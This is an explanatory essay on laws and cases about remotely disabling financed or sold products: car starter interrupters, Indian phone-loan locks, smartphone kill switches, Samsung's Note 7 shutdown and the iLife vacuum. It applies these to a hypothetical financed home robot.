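California regulates a narrower group, the "buy-here-pay-here" dealers who sell cars and provide the loans themselves. The California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015) describes an earlier rule that required dealers to tell buyers to expect at least 48 hours' warning. California now also requires a first warning five days ahead for customers who pay weekly and ten days ahead for everyone else, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The first draft of the bill that introduced the disclosure rule would have banned the devices, but dealers and the companies that sell the technology lobbied against it, Auto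 Dealer Today reported.

Connecticut's rule covers secured property in general, not just cars. A consumer must agree separately to what the state calls electronic self-help, and the lender must give 15 days' notice that explains the alleged breach and names a contact. Under the text at FindLaw, borrowers can also recover consequential damages, such as wages lost because a car wouldn't start, even if the contract excludes them. A lender may not disable the property if it has reason to know that doing so will substantially harm public health or safety.

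### Reported harms and the lenders' reply

Crootof repeats accounts from a 2014 *New York Times* article of parents who couldn't take their children to the emergency room and people stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods. One man said his lender routinely shut down his car even when he was up to date with his $362 monthly payments, and that he once had to rig the starter with a screwdriver to get home. Cars were also reportedly disabled while idling at an intersection. A device that blocks only the starter shouldn't be able to stop a running engine, so either the engine had already stopped or the device could do more.

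These anecdotes show that lenders can't easily tell when a shutdown is safe, though not how often a lock puts somebody in danger. Crootof notes that one lender typically disabled cars when they were parked at the borrower's home or workplace. That avoids stranding people on the road, but a parent at home may still need the car if a child falls ill at night.

Lenders reply that without the device many of these borrowers would have no car. A bank that can't check someone's credit history, or finds a poor one, may still lend if it can disable the car as soon as the borrower misses a payment. Crootof accepts that companies may pass on their savings through lower prices or loans to riskier customers. She adds that locks can prevent confrontations between borrowers and repossession agents, which are sometimes dangerous for both.

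The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. To learn whether locks lower interest rates or only raise lenders' profits, researchers would need to compare similar borrowers with and without them. Fewer defaults would help lenders but wouldn't show that borrowers are better off, because someone who needs a car to get to work will pay the car lender first and may fall behind on the rent instead.

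### Crootof's case for liability

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that companies should be held responsible for foreseeable harm when they remotely change or disable a product. She calls connected devices "contracts that can hurt you." She says several areas of law that might protect an injured customer fail for different reasons, and that most of these failures stem from the contract.

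A buyer's most obvious claims are trespass to chattels and conversion. Trespass to chattels is interference with another person's property, and conversion is interference so serious that the wrongdoer may have to pay the full value of the property. Both require that the owner did not consent, but buyers usually consent in advance through the terms of service or loan contract. A warranty claim may fail because the seller disclaimed the warranty, or because a court decides that the customer mainly bought a service. Companies can't contract out of product liability law, but a claim under it requires a fault in manufacturing, design or warnings, and a car that stops on its lender's command may have none of these.

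She proposes that companies owe a duty, to bystanders as well as users, to interfere with devices remotely only when it is reasonably safe. The duty would grow stricter as the possible harm became more serious, so disabling a fitness tracker would rarely breach it, while disabling a pacemaker almost certainly would. Courts could build the duty into an implied warranty or recognise an "interference defect" as a new kind of product fault. For devices on which people's lives depend, they could go further and treat the company as a fiduciary, which must put the user's interests first, as a doctor must with a patient.

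Crootof thinks a customer who stops paying has less reason to complain than one who loses a device for trying to limit its surveillance, and she accepts that a company may end a subscription that nobody is paying for. The duty she proposes would therefore let lenders keep their locks but hold them responsible for disabling a device at a time or in a way that foreseeably gets someone hurt.

A lock tends to come sooner than repossession and gives the borrower less chance to object or negotiate. USASF locked cars after five days, often by mistake, and a driver might not discover the lock until she needed the car. These differences matter because a lock might otherwise seem to do nothing new. As Crootof concedes, a repossessed car can't take a child to hospital either, and the law doesn't usually make the lender pay for that.

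Cost is a more serious problem. If lenders have to insure against injuries, they will probably charge borrowers more or turn some of them away, and those borrowers have few alternatives. Crootof accepts that liability may discourage some innovation and thinks "a light chill may be warranted" if the alternative is a significant risk to people's safety. Whether it is warranted in lending depends on how many people would lose access to credit, which nobody can estimate well without better data on what the locks achieve.

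Crootof acknowledges that liability could also increase surveillance. A lender that must avoid disabling a car on the way to hospital has a reason to track where it is going. Giving the driver an emergency override, as Nevada does, is simpler because the lender doesn't need to know why she is using it. Crootof also doubts that lawsuits alone would be enough. Many harms are too small to justify the cost of suing, and contracts often send disputes to private arbitration and rule out group claims. Legislatures can at least set notice periods before anyone gets hurt.

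### Phones bought on credit in India

India has already had much of this debate over phones. A finance lock works against the person holding the phone, unlike a theft lock, which the owner controls. In 2024 the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, asked lenders to stop locking phones after consumers complained, according to LoansJagat's *RBI Proposes Allowing Lenders to Lock Customer’s Phone for Defaulting in EMIs* (2026). By October 2025 the bank was studying whether to allow the practice again.

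Lenders had a stronger argument for locking phones than cars, because a cheap phone is hardly worth repossessing. FinBox's *The Pattern #205* (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells software to lenders, calls the lock a substitute for collateral on a ₹12,000 phone, which costs well under $200. FinBox argues that without the lock, lenders must absorb higher losses or stop lending to people with low incomes and no credit history. The newsletter also cites a 20% month-on-month rise in borrowers not repaying phone loans, reported by a collections firm, which profits from collecting debts. The figure doesn't show that the lack of a lock caused the rise.

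India's central bank published draft rules on debt recovery in February 2026. Fintech Biz News' *Lenders Can Disable Functionalities Of Financed Tablet, Phone To Recover Dues* (2026) reports that the bank received submissions about letting lenders lock financed devices, and that a revised draft in May allowed it. Lenders would have had to wait until a loan was 90 days overdue and send two notices first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes To Lock Loan Financed Phones In case Of Default* (2026).

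The Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued its final rules on August 6, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. They shorten the wait considerably, letting a bank start restricting a phone, tablet or laptop once the loan is 30 days overdue and apply the full set of restrictions after 60 days. The bank can do this only to recover the loan that paid for the device, and the contract must clearly allow it. The rules for commercial banks don't bind every lender, but the May proposals also covered non-bank finance companies, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Allows Lenders to Disable Mobile Phones of Loan Defaulters*.

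Indian banks have to limit a phone's functions gradually instead of disabling it all at once. Incoming calls, text messages and emergency features must always work, and outgoing calls must work until the loan is 60 days overdue. The restrictions also can't stop borrowers from doing their jobs. The May draft protected internet access too, according to CAalley's *Financiers can't block borrower phones, online shaming barred* (2026), but the final list of essential functions leaves it out. A delivery rider should still have a claim to mobile data because he needs it for work. But his bank will have to learn what his job requires, and the same rules forbid it to look through his contacts, messages or location history.

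Banks must remove the restrictions within an hour of receiving the money. If they are late, or restrict a phone wrongly, they owe the borrower ₹250 an hour, and the borrower doesn't have to prove a loss. Total compensation can't exceed the amount of the loan. On a ₹12,000 loan, a bank would reach that limit after 48 hours. It could then leave the phone locked for another week without owing any more under this rule, so the compensation gives it little reason to fix a mistake after the second day.

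### One missed instalment on a home robot

Suppose the daughter borrows the full $20,000 price of her father's robot over five years at 10% interest. She will pay about $425 a month, or roughly $25,500 in total. A lock can stop the whole machine over one missed instalment, which is about 2% of the robot's price. The lock becomes more disproportionate to the debt as she repays the loan. After four years she will have paid about $20,400 and will owe about $4,800, but the lender will still be able to disable the robot completely.

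If the lender followed USASF's timetable, the father would hear warning tones for four days and lose the use of the robot on the fifth, perhaps because his daughter's bank card had expired. Ordinary repossession would protect him better, because someone would have to enter his flat to take the robot and he could refuse to let them in. A remote lock gives him no chance to refuse, although he never signed the loan contract and may not know that it allows the lender to lock the robot.

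Existing rules would help him less than their wording might suggest.

| Rule | Covers a home robot? | Earliest lock | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's law on financed cars | No | 30 days after a missed payment, with 48 hours' notice | At least two 24-hour emergency starts per payment cycle |
| Connecticut's law on secured loans | Yes | 15 days after notice | No lock if the lender has reason to know it will substantially harm public health or safety |
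| India's rules on phones, tablets and laptops | No | 30 days overdue for the first limits, 60 for the full set | Calls in, texts, emergency features and access for work |

Connecticut's law is the only one of the three that would apply, and it would give the daughter at least two weeks to sort out a failed payment. The state has a matching rule for leased goods, according to Trellis' *Sec. 42a-2a-702*, so a family that leased a robot would get the same notice. The safety exception may not protect the father, because a court could decide that harm to one man isn't harm to public health or safety. Crootof's proposed duty would protect him better, since it covers any user the company could foresee hurting. The daughter could strengthen his position by telling the lender in writing, before she signs, that he relies on the robot for care.

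Nevada's emergency starts make sense for a car because people rarely need to rush to hospital. The father needs his meals every day, and two emergency starts would guarantee him only two days of help in a month. India's approach fits care much better. A lender could turn off laundry and entertainment after 30 days but leave the robot able to bring food, help him stand and call for help. The lock would have to separate care from other tasks, and someone other than the lender should decide which tasks count as care.

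Lenders would object that a lock gets buyers to pay only because losing the device hurts. If the father bought the robot mainly for care, exempting those functions from the lock would leave the lender with little leverage, and it might ask for a larger deposit or a higher interest rate. The protection seems worth the extra money, because a man who needs the robot to get out of his chair can't wait for a payment dispute to end, and the lender can still sue for what it is owed.

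A law for robots would also have to cover manufacturers that lend to their own customers. Forrest and Caravello mention that Neo is available on a payment plan. A bank needs the manufacturer's help to lock a robot, but a manufacturer that provides the loan can do it alone. If lawmakers copied Nevada's exemption for manufacturers, the rules would not apply to the lender that could disable the robot most easily.

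## Phone kill-switch laws: a switch the owner controls

Much the same software that lets a lender lock a phone can make it useless to a thief. In 2014 Minnesota and then California passed laws requiring anti-theft tools on new smartphones. People called both of them kill-switch laws, although only California's requires a kill switch.

### What the two laws require

California's law, SB 962, applies to smartphones made since July 1, 2015, and sold in the state. The text in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) requires a tool that can keep an unauthorised person from using a phone's "essential features", which are calls, texts, web browsing and apps. The tool doesn't have to block 911, public emergency alerts or an emergency number the owner chose in advance. It must survive a factory reset so that a thief can't remove the lock by wiping the phone.

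Minnesota's law applies from the same date but requires much less. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, a new phone must have "antitheft functionality", or be able to download it, at no cost to the buyer. The act doesn't define the term, so an app that merely shows the phone on a map might comply. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) pointed out this gap within a day of the governor's signature. The legislative analyst Eleff (2014), in *Bill Summary*, describes an earlier, stronger House bill that required a real kill switch and made carriers provide theft insurance if they didn't comply.

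| | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| What the lock must disable | Calls, texts, browsing and apps | Not specified |
| Who may trigger it | Not specified | Not specified |
| On by default? | No, but the phone must prompt the user to turn it on during setup | Not specified |
| Opting out | At any time, by an authorised user or someone that user picks | Not specified |
| Reversal | An authorised user must be able to restore the phone | Not specified |
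| Penalty | $500 to $2,500 per phone for knowingly selling one that doesn't comply | None in the act for new phones |

California's law gives the user control over opting out and restoring the phone, but it doesn't limit who may start the lock. It also doesn't define "authorized user", which matters when one person pays for a phone and another carries it. Only public prosecutors can sue for the penalty, so a theft victim whose lock fails receives none of that money.

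The other half of Minnesota's act targets the resale market. Dealers in used phones must record each seller's identity, film the seller's face and pay by mailed cheque or electronic transfer instead of cash. Deliberately breaking these rules is a misdemeanour.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed SB 962. In a letter to a legislator, EFF (2014) agreed that anti-theft tools could help but objected to a mandate, partly because phones already had such tools. That was true of iPhones, which had come with a lock since 2013. The bill fell short in its first Senate vote, 19 to 17, before passing 26 to 8, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *SB 962*.

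### Officials need a judge

A tool that disables stolen phones could also disable protesters' phones, so SB 962 makes any government request to cut off communications through the tool subject to section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code. That section, as Public.Law reproduces it, generally required officials to get a judge's order first.

California repealed section 7908 in 2017, but that year's edition of SB 962 still refers to it. The outdated reference probably makes little difference, because the repealing bill (LegiScan, *Government interruption of communications*, 2017) put similar rules into the Penal Code for officials who interrupt phone service by any means.

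To authorize an interruption, a judge must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, and that the public faces serious, direct and immediate danger unless officials act at once. The interruption must be narrow and leave people ample other ways to communicate. This test was still in force in January 2026, according to FindLaw. If someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, officials can act first, but they must apply to the court within six hours if possible, and always within 24. Customers can ask the court to restore their service. The rules exempt interruptions that the customer agrees to, so they don't delay a theft victim.

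The rules also exempt interruptions made under a customer's contract, and they cover only services that connect to the phone network and must offer 911. An official who persuaded a company to disable someone's apps but not their calls might therefore not need an order. Disabling a home robot's arms wouldn't count as interrupting phone service, so a legislature would have to write separate rules to give robots the same protection.

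### How a phone stays tied to an account

Apple calls its version Activation Lock. According to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to the British Parliament, it turns on automatically when someone enables Find My, the company's service for locating lost devices, and locks the phone to that person's Apple account.

The lock matters most when a thief erases the phone and tries to set it up again. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple's servers before anyone can use it. Gary Davis, a senior Apple director, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that Apple checks the phone's IMEI, the serial number of its modem, and looks for signs of fraud before deciding whether to activate it. If the phone is still linked to someone's account, the thief needs that person's credentials. Google's equivalent for Android phones, factory reset protection, also requires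 the previous owner's login.

Erasing the phone doesn't help the thief because the record of its owner is on the company's server. But keeping the record there also limits the owner's control. An owner who forgets the password has to convince the company that the phone is theirs, and the company could refuse or unlock the phone for someone else. So the company has the technical ability to overrule the owner, even though the owner has the authority to use the lock.

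### Thieves adapt

In February 2015, officials in San Francisco, New York and London who had campaigned for kill switches announced that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved. These declines came before either state's requirement took effect, so they can't show that the mandates worked.

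Evidence on the mandates themselves is much thinner. Dion Price, chief executive of Trustonic, which sells phone-locking systems, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that California's mandate had cut thefts by about half before the effect wore off. He gave no source, and he said the mandate dated from six or seven years earlier, though it had been in force for almost ten. No study seems to compare thefts in places with and without such a law.

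Phone theft can be high even when most owners use a lock, as it later was in London. By 2025, 91% of Apple's British users had Activation Lock on. Yet victims in London reported about 64,000 stolen phones in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024, about 80% of them iPhones. Stolen phones sold on the street for £300 to £400 each.

Some thieves watched people type their passcodes in bars, then stole the phones and used the codes to get into the victims' accounts. Apple responded in 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from familiar places, changing the account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. Users had to turn the feature on themselves, and by June 2025 about 55% of eligible British devices had it on.

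Gangs also sent phones abroad, often wrapped in foil to block tracking. The Metropolitan Police gave Apple and Google the serial numbers of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. Algeria accounted for about 28%, and China and Hong Kong together for another 28%. One smuggling network sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025.

Phones that thieves can't unlock still have valuable parts. Apple told MPs that a phone's parts can be worth more in total than the phone itself, and in October 2024 it extended Activation Lock to them. A stolen part still works in another iPhone, but not as well, because the repairer can't pair it with that phone.

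It isn't clear how many phones end up as parts, though Price estimated 7% to 9% worldwide. The Independent reported that MPs also doubted that parts were the main trade, citing police figures that 78% of stolen devices later connected to networks overseas. A connection doesn't prove that a phone was usable, since a locked phone may go online only to contact the activation server. But the head of the Metropolitan Police later said that most stolen phones had been reactivated because of security flaws, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*.

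Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, warned the committee that if a lock only reduced a phone's value, gangs might steal more phones to make up for the lower price. She thought the aim should be to remove the value completely.

### The British fight over a police block

The Metropolitan Police wanted a block that didn't depend on the owner's account. From October 2023 they asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to phones reported stolen, identifying them by IMEI. British mobile networks already blocked such phones, but the body that coordinates blocking between networks covers only about 10% of operators worldwide, with poor coverage in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. A block by Apple or Google could work in all those places.

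The police argued that a mistaken block would do little harm because the company could lift it. Commander James Conway compared blocking a phone to cancelling a bank card. His colleague Darren Scates told MPs that Vodafone had seen no significant abuse of the existing network blocks. Kit Malthouse, an MP and former policing minister, suspected that the delay was commercial, since victims buy replacement phones and the stolen ones may keep earning money for the companies. Davis denied that Apple benefits from theft.

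Davis's main worry was that the person reporting a theft might not be the owner. He said more than 1,000 people a month impersonate Apple's customers to get their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineering manager, said Google could already shut out a stolen phone through the owner's account. He thought the industry would have to agree before using the networks' blacklist for anything else.

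Vodafone's experience is reassuring, but it may not apply to cloud blocks. A phone that a network has blocked can still use Wi-Fi, while a cloud block would disable much more and would work in any country. That would make a false report more useful to a blackmailer, who would no longer need to break into the victim's account. The danger would depend largely on how quickly the real owner could get the block lifted.

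After the hearing, Apple told the committee that it was "now considering how IMEI-blocking could be enacted". BBC News' *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* reported in October 2025 that Google still called its existing protections a "robust solution". The police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, threatened to ask the government to legislate.

The Metropolitan Police and Apple reached an agreement in June 2026. The force announced in *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* that Apple had tightened its security worldwide and that the two would share the identifiers of stolen phones to see whether the phones reappeared. Apple now turns on Stolen Device Protection by default. Its iOS 26.4 update also makes it harder to reset a stolen iPhone or set it up as new, according to Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026).

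Apple thus strengthened the lock that the owner controls. The announcement doesn't mention any power for the police to block a phone. The police still want a law that would make any phone stolen in the UK "effectively unusable", and they cite a poll in which 83% of 1,109 adults supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones. But the police had told MPs that someone could always undo a mistake, and a permanent block would lack that safeguard.

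### Better locks or more arrests?

The most direct evidence that Apple's change worked is that fewer stolen phones were reactivated. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* reports a drop of around 60%. The effect on theft itself is harder to judge.

London had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The total for January to August fell 19%, from 49,136 in 2025 to 39,793 in 2026. The "four-year low" in the title refers to August 2026, which had 3,963 offences, still more than the 3,311 in August 2022. The police compiled these figures and have an interest in showing that their campaign succeeded.

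The 12% fall in 2025 came before Apple's change, so something else must have caused it, and policing is the obvious candidate. Officers made more than 700 arrests in September 2026, and 9to5Mac reports a new policy that lets police drivers knock thieves off their bikes.

The location of the fall also points to policing. London had about 6,700 fewer phone thefts and robberies in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. About 4,500 of that reduction was in Westminster, where the police had concentrated their efforts. These figures imply a fall of 46% in Westminster but only about 10% in the rest of the city. A worldwide software change should have deterred thieves in every borough, so it probably explains only a small part of Westminster's improvement.

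Comparing thefts of iPhones and Android phones on the same streets would be a better test, because thieves would face the same police whichever phone they took. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Samsung and Google were making similar changes and some thieves may have switched from iPhones to other phones.

Better locks have also made the owner's password more valuable to thieves, who can keep pursuing the owner long after the theft. The police report that criminals now contact victims on their other devices, pose as trusted organisations and ask for account details, and that some use threats.

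### Locked phones without a thief

An activation server can't distinguish a thief from someone who bought a phone honestly from an owner who forgot to sign out. Apple advises people to check for Activation Lock before they buy a used iPhone, and it won't repair a locked phone or accept one for trade-in. If the buyer can't reach the previous owner, a phone in perfect condition may be usable only for parts.

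The lock now reduces the value of those parts too. Apple (2025) lists the Face ID sensor, display and battery among the parts the lock covers on the iPhone 15 and later. The customer gets a warning if a replacement part came from a locked phone, and the part may not work as expected. This makes stolen parts harder to sell, but it also somewhat restricts repairs that use parts from locked phones that nobody stole. It is unclear how many usable phones and parts go to waste this way.

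The account can also belong to the wrong person. If a man sets up his girlfriend's phone under his own account, he can track it, lock it and erase it, and the server will treat him as the owner. Even if she paid for the phone and carries it every day, she can't undo his lock without his password.

The police told MPs that someone might misuse a block in a coercive relationship, for example. Vodafone's lack of significant cases is weak evidence here, because a victim may be too frightened to complain or may not know who blocked the phone. In the United States, the Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets survivors of domestic abuse separate their phone line from a contract they share with the abuser, but this doesn't release the handset from the abuser's account.

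Protecting this woman conflicts with stopping thieves. Stolen Device Protection makes it harder to change an account without the account holder's face or fingerprint, so it can also strengthen a controlling partner's hold on the phone. Companies could let her take over the phone with proof of purchase, but a thief might forge a receipt. A person could review both sides' evidence, but that would be slower and cost the company money.

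### The same lock on a robot

The phone lock has been fairly easy to accept because owners can decline it or undo it, and it usually hurts thieves. A wrongful lock is also seldom dangerous. The owner can still call an ambulance from a locked phone, and the phone won't fall on anyone when it locks, as a robot might when it shuts off.

A robot might be lifting someone when the lock takes effect. Suppose the father takes his robot to his sister's house, and his daughter sees an unfamiliar address in the app and reports the robot stolen just as it is helping him out of a chair. As with an emergency stop, the robot should put down whatever or whomever it is holding and reach a stable position before it locks. This would give a real thief an extra minute or two, which seems acceptable.

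Makers may be able to deter theft without a remote command that stops a robot in the middle of a task. They could copy the most useful part of Activation Lock by requiring the owner's credentials to set up an erased robot. The robot would already be idle at that point, so locking it wouldn't hurt anyone. A passcode at start-up would keep thieves from using a robot they hadn't erased.

SB 962 applies only to phone handsets, so it wouldn't cover the robot, but its exception for 911 would be worth copying in a law for robots. A locked robot should still be able to call for help and release its grip. The law should also specify who counts as an authorised user, which SB 962 doesn't. If only the daughter's account counts, the father can't restore the machine he depends on. Giving him his own passcode would solve that, although a fraudster might find it easier to trick him into revealing a passcode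 than to trick his daughter.

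## Manufacturers who can disable products already sold

An iPhone's theft lock runs on Apple's servers, but Apple normally lets the owner decide whether to use it. Other companies have disabled products on their own initiative, sometimes against the owner's wishes. A lender that locks a car is still owed money, but a manufacturer has usually received the full price, so it needs another reason to interfere with something in a customer's home.

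### Samsung's recalled phones

The best reason for a manufacturer to disable a product it has sold is to prevent injuries. Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016 with batteries that could overheat and catch fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall notice, *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016), covered about 1.9 million phones in the United States. Samsung had received 96 US reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. The notice told owners to switch the phones off and offered a refund or a replacement, but many people kept theirs.

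Samsung restricted the recalled Galaxy Note 7 in stages. On November 4, 2016, when customers had exchanged or returned nearly 85% of the phones, it announced an update that would cap charging at 60% (Weiss, 2016). By December 9 the share had passed 93%, and Samsung said it would begin releasing another update on December 19 that would stop the remaining American phones from charging or working as mobile devices. Owners could still get a refund.

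Verizon, the largest American carrier, refused to send the December update (Fortune, 2016). It was worried about customers who had no other phone, according to MacRumors (2016). A week later Verizon (2016) agreed to send the update but postponed it until January 5, so that people could still reach their families, first responders and doctors during the holiday travel season. T-Mobile scheduled the update for December 27, AT&T for January 5 and Sprint for January 8.

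Verizon's objection was reasonable. If 7% of the recalled phones had not been returned, that left about 133,000. At the rate of the earlier reports, those phones would have caused about seven more cases of overheating and one burn over another couple of months. The true risk of a phone in daily use was probably higher, because many people had stopped using theirs. Still, a few of the 133,000 owners would surely have needed an ambulance in that time, and some of them might have had no other phone.

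The best argument for Samsung is that a burning phone endangers people other than its owner. An owner who has read the warnings can accept the risk for himself, but not for the other passengers on a plane. Leaving emergency calls on wouldn't have removed the danger, because a phone needs a charged battery to make calls.

The update didn't reach everyone, or didn't work on every phone. In mid-January, "thousands" of Verizon customers were still using theirs (Pressman, 2017, *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*). Android Authority reported that Verizon then said it would block their outgoing calls, except to 911 and its own customer service, and might charge them the full retail price. Blocking calls would make the phones much less useful but wouldn't reduce the risk of fire. By January 23, customers worldwide had returned more than 96% of the 3 million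 phones sold, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. It's hard to tell how many of these returns were due to the updates, because Samsung was also offering refunds and credits.

Verizon could delay the shutdown because the update went through the carriers. A robot on home Wi-Fi can take commands directly from its maker, so no other company could delay a shutdown even if the father needed the robot to get his meals over Christmas.

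### The harvesters taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and drove some more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. The account came from a contact in Melitopol whom CNN didn't name for safety reasons. It is unclear from the account whether Deere or the dealer sent the command. The contact also said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still make money from the parts.

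Few people would object to this use of a lock, because the dealer wanted the machines back or at least useless, and a harvester that won't start in Chechnya doesn't hurt anyone. But a maker that uses a theft lock has to decide who the thief is, and that will seldom be as obvious as it was in Melitopol. Divorcing spouses may each report the other for taking the robot. A family that buys a used Neo in good faith may look like an unauthorised user to 1X, whose pre-order terms forbid resale.

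The case also worried people who had no sympathy for the thieves, because a command that stops a stolen harvester could also stop a farmer's own during the harvest. Deere already had a reputation for using software to control repairs. An intruder or a hostile government might also gain access to the shutdown command.

### The doorbell and the Amazon account

Manufacturers sometimes disable products because of what they think a customer has done. On May 24, 2023, an Amazon driver delivered a package to the house of Brandon Jackson, a software engineer in Maryland, and reported hearing a racist remark from the doorbell. The next day Amazon locked Jackson out of his account, and his Echo speakers stopped responding to his requests.

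Jackson, who is Black, wrote in a blog post that nobody had been home. His doorbell, made by another company, had automatically asked, "Excuse me, can I help you?" He sent Amazon the video, but the company did not restore his account until May 31. Amazon later said its investigation had found that he did nothing inappropriate, and that it was looking at ways to prevent a repeat.

Headlines about a man locked out of his smart home overstated what happened. Jackson could still get into the house, and he could control many of his devices through Apple's Siri because he had set them up to run locally. Someone who had relied on Amazon for everything would have lost much more.

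Amazon had a good reason to act, since drivers shouldn't have to put up with abuse. But it could have protected them by suspending deliveries to the address while it investigated. Disabling the speakers did nothing for the drivers, and happened because one account controlled both the customer's shopping and the devices in the house.

Home robots that depend on remote helpers will raise the same problem. The father might shout at a helper, perhaps because he has dementia and doesn't understand why a stranger's voice is coming out of the machine. The maker would be right to let the helper end the session, and might reasonably stop offering him sessions for a while. If it suspended the whole account, he would also lose functions that don't involve a helper.

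### The vacuum that stopped sending data

Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, monitored the network traffic of his $300 iLife A11 robot vacuum and found that it was constantly sending data to the manufacturer. He blocked the servers that collected the data but not those that delivered software updates. The vacuum worked for a while and then wouldn't turn on. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that the manufacturer deliberately disabled the vacuum, which the evidence doesn't establish.

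| What Narayanan observed | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vacuum failed some time after he blocked the data servers | The block had something to do with it | Whether the software simply failed when it got no reply |
| It worked at the service centre but failed again at his home, several times | The hardware was sound | Whether the reset or the open network fixed it |
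| A command in its log had the same time as the failure | The failure came from outside the vacuum | Who or what sent the command, and why |
| It started again once he reversed the command | The command had disabled it | Whether iLife intended to disable it |

Narayanan concluded that someone had sent a "kill command". He thought it could have been a punishment or an automated system enforcing compliance. Tom's Hardware was less cautious and wrote that the maker "decided to just kill it altogether". Neither that article nor 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* includes a reply from iLife, and the company doesn't seem to have answered publicly.

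A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article suggested a more innocent explanation, that a maker might use the data to check that its robots were operating safely, especially if it could be liable for injuries. A server might then treat a vacuum that stopped sending data as faulty. Even so, iLife should have told the owner. The technicians kept returning the vacuum as working and eventually refused to look at it again because the warranty had run out.

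iLife had told customers that the vacuum mapped their homes, according to 80 Level, but not what data it shared or that the company could disable it. Narayanan got it working again without the company's servers, using custom hardware and his own software. Most owners couldn't do that, but a maker can offer the same thing as a setting. DJI has added one to its Romo 2 vacuum, which can go offline and keep working, as Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reports.

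### What buyers agree to

Customers often give companies permission to disable products without noticing. Amazon's conditions of use let it refuse service and close accounts at its discretion. Those conditions also apply to robots, because Amazon has sold a small wheeled robot, Astro, that needs an Amazon account. Odd.Bot's "fair use" clause is more explicit, because it covers access to the robot itself.

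The limits 1X places on Neo's buyers don't by themselves give it permission to disable the robot. If the daughter broke the domestic-use rule by hiring the robot out to a neighbour, 1X could complain of a breach of contract, but to justify locking the robot it should have to point to a clause in which she agreed to that. The distinction is weaker for a subscriber, because 1X still owns the robot and can end the subscription.

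In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices even if the customer signed the contract. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Samsung's action probably wouldn't count as unfair, since the company was preventing fires and offered refunds. A maker that locked a care robot because of a mistaken complaint would find its action much harder to defend. Consumers can't sue under the federal rule, and the Commission is unlikely to open a case over one disabled vacuum, but many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

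European consumers have somewhat better protection against unfair contract terms. Under the EU's 1993 directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end the contract at its discretion when the customer can't do the same, or change a product's characteristics without a valid reason. A clause that lets a manufacturer lock a product for any reason looks open to challenge, while one limited to dangerous faults would probably be upheld.

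Computer misuse law seems to fit the iLife case. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and making a system unavailable can count as damage. The case would then depend on authorisation, which the maker will say the customer gave. In 2010 a federal court in California rejected claims by iPhone owners whose phones had stopped working after an update, because they had installed it voluntarily. Narayanan might have a better argument, because he didn't choose to install the command that stopped his vacuum. But a private lawsuit generally requires losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Exceptions, including those for physical injury and interference with medical care, might help a man who relied on his robot.

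Warranty law gives buyers limited protection against a maker that disables their product. The implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose applies to their condition at the time of sale, and a robot that worked until its maker locked it was fit when sold. A buyer could argue that an undisclosed lock was a defect from the start. American makers that give a written warranty can't disclaim the implied one completely, but they can often limit how long it lasts. The implied warranty on the father's robot might therefore expire before his daughter finishes paying for the robot.

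### Why a maker might be afraid to give up its switch

Suppose a manufacturer learns that one of its robot models sometimes grips too hard. The company could disable every unit that afternoon. If it waits and a robot breaks a child's wrist, the parents' lawyer will ask why it didn't shut them off. A company without a remote switch could answer that it had no way to stop the robots.

American law doesn't usually require a company to recall a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, would hold a seller liable for failing to recall only if a government order required the recall or if the seller volunteered to do a recall and carried it out carelessly. This is partly because recalls are expensive. That reason is weaker when a company can stop every unit with one command, so courts may come to expect more of such companies.

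The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence in 1947. A defendant is liable for not taking a precaution if the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the harm, or *B* < *PL*. If each robot has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing an injury that costs $500,000, the expected harm is $500 a year. Sending a lock command costs the maker almost nothing. If a court counts only the maker's costs, the maker would be negligent under the formula for not locking every robot.

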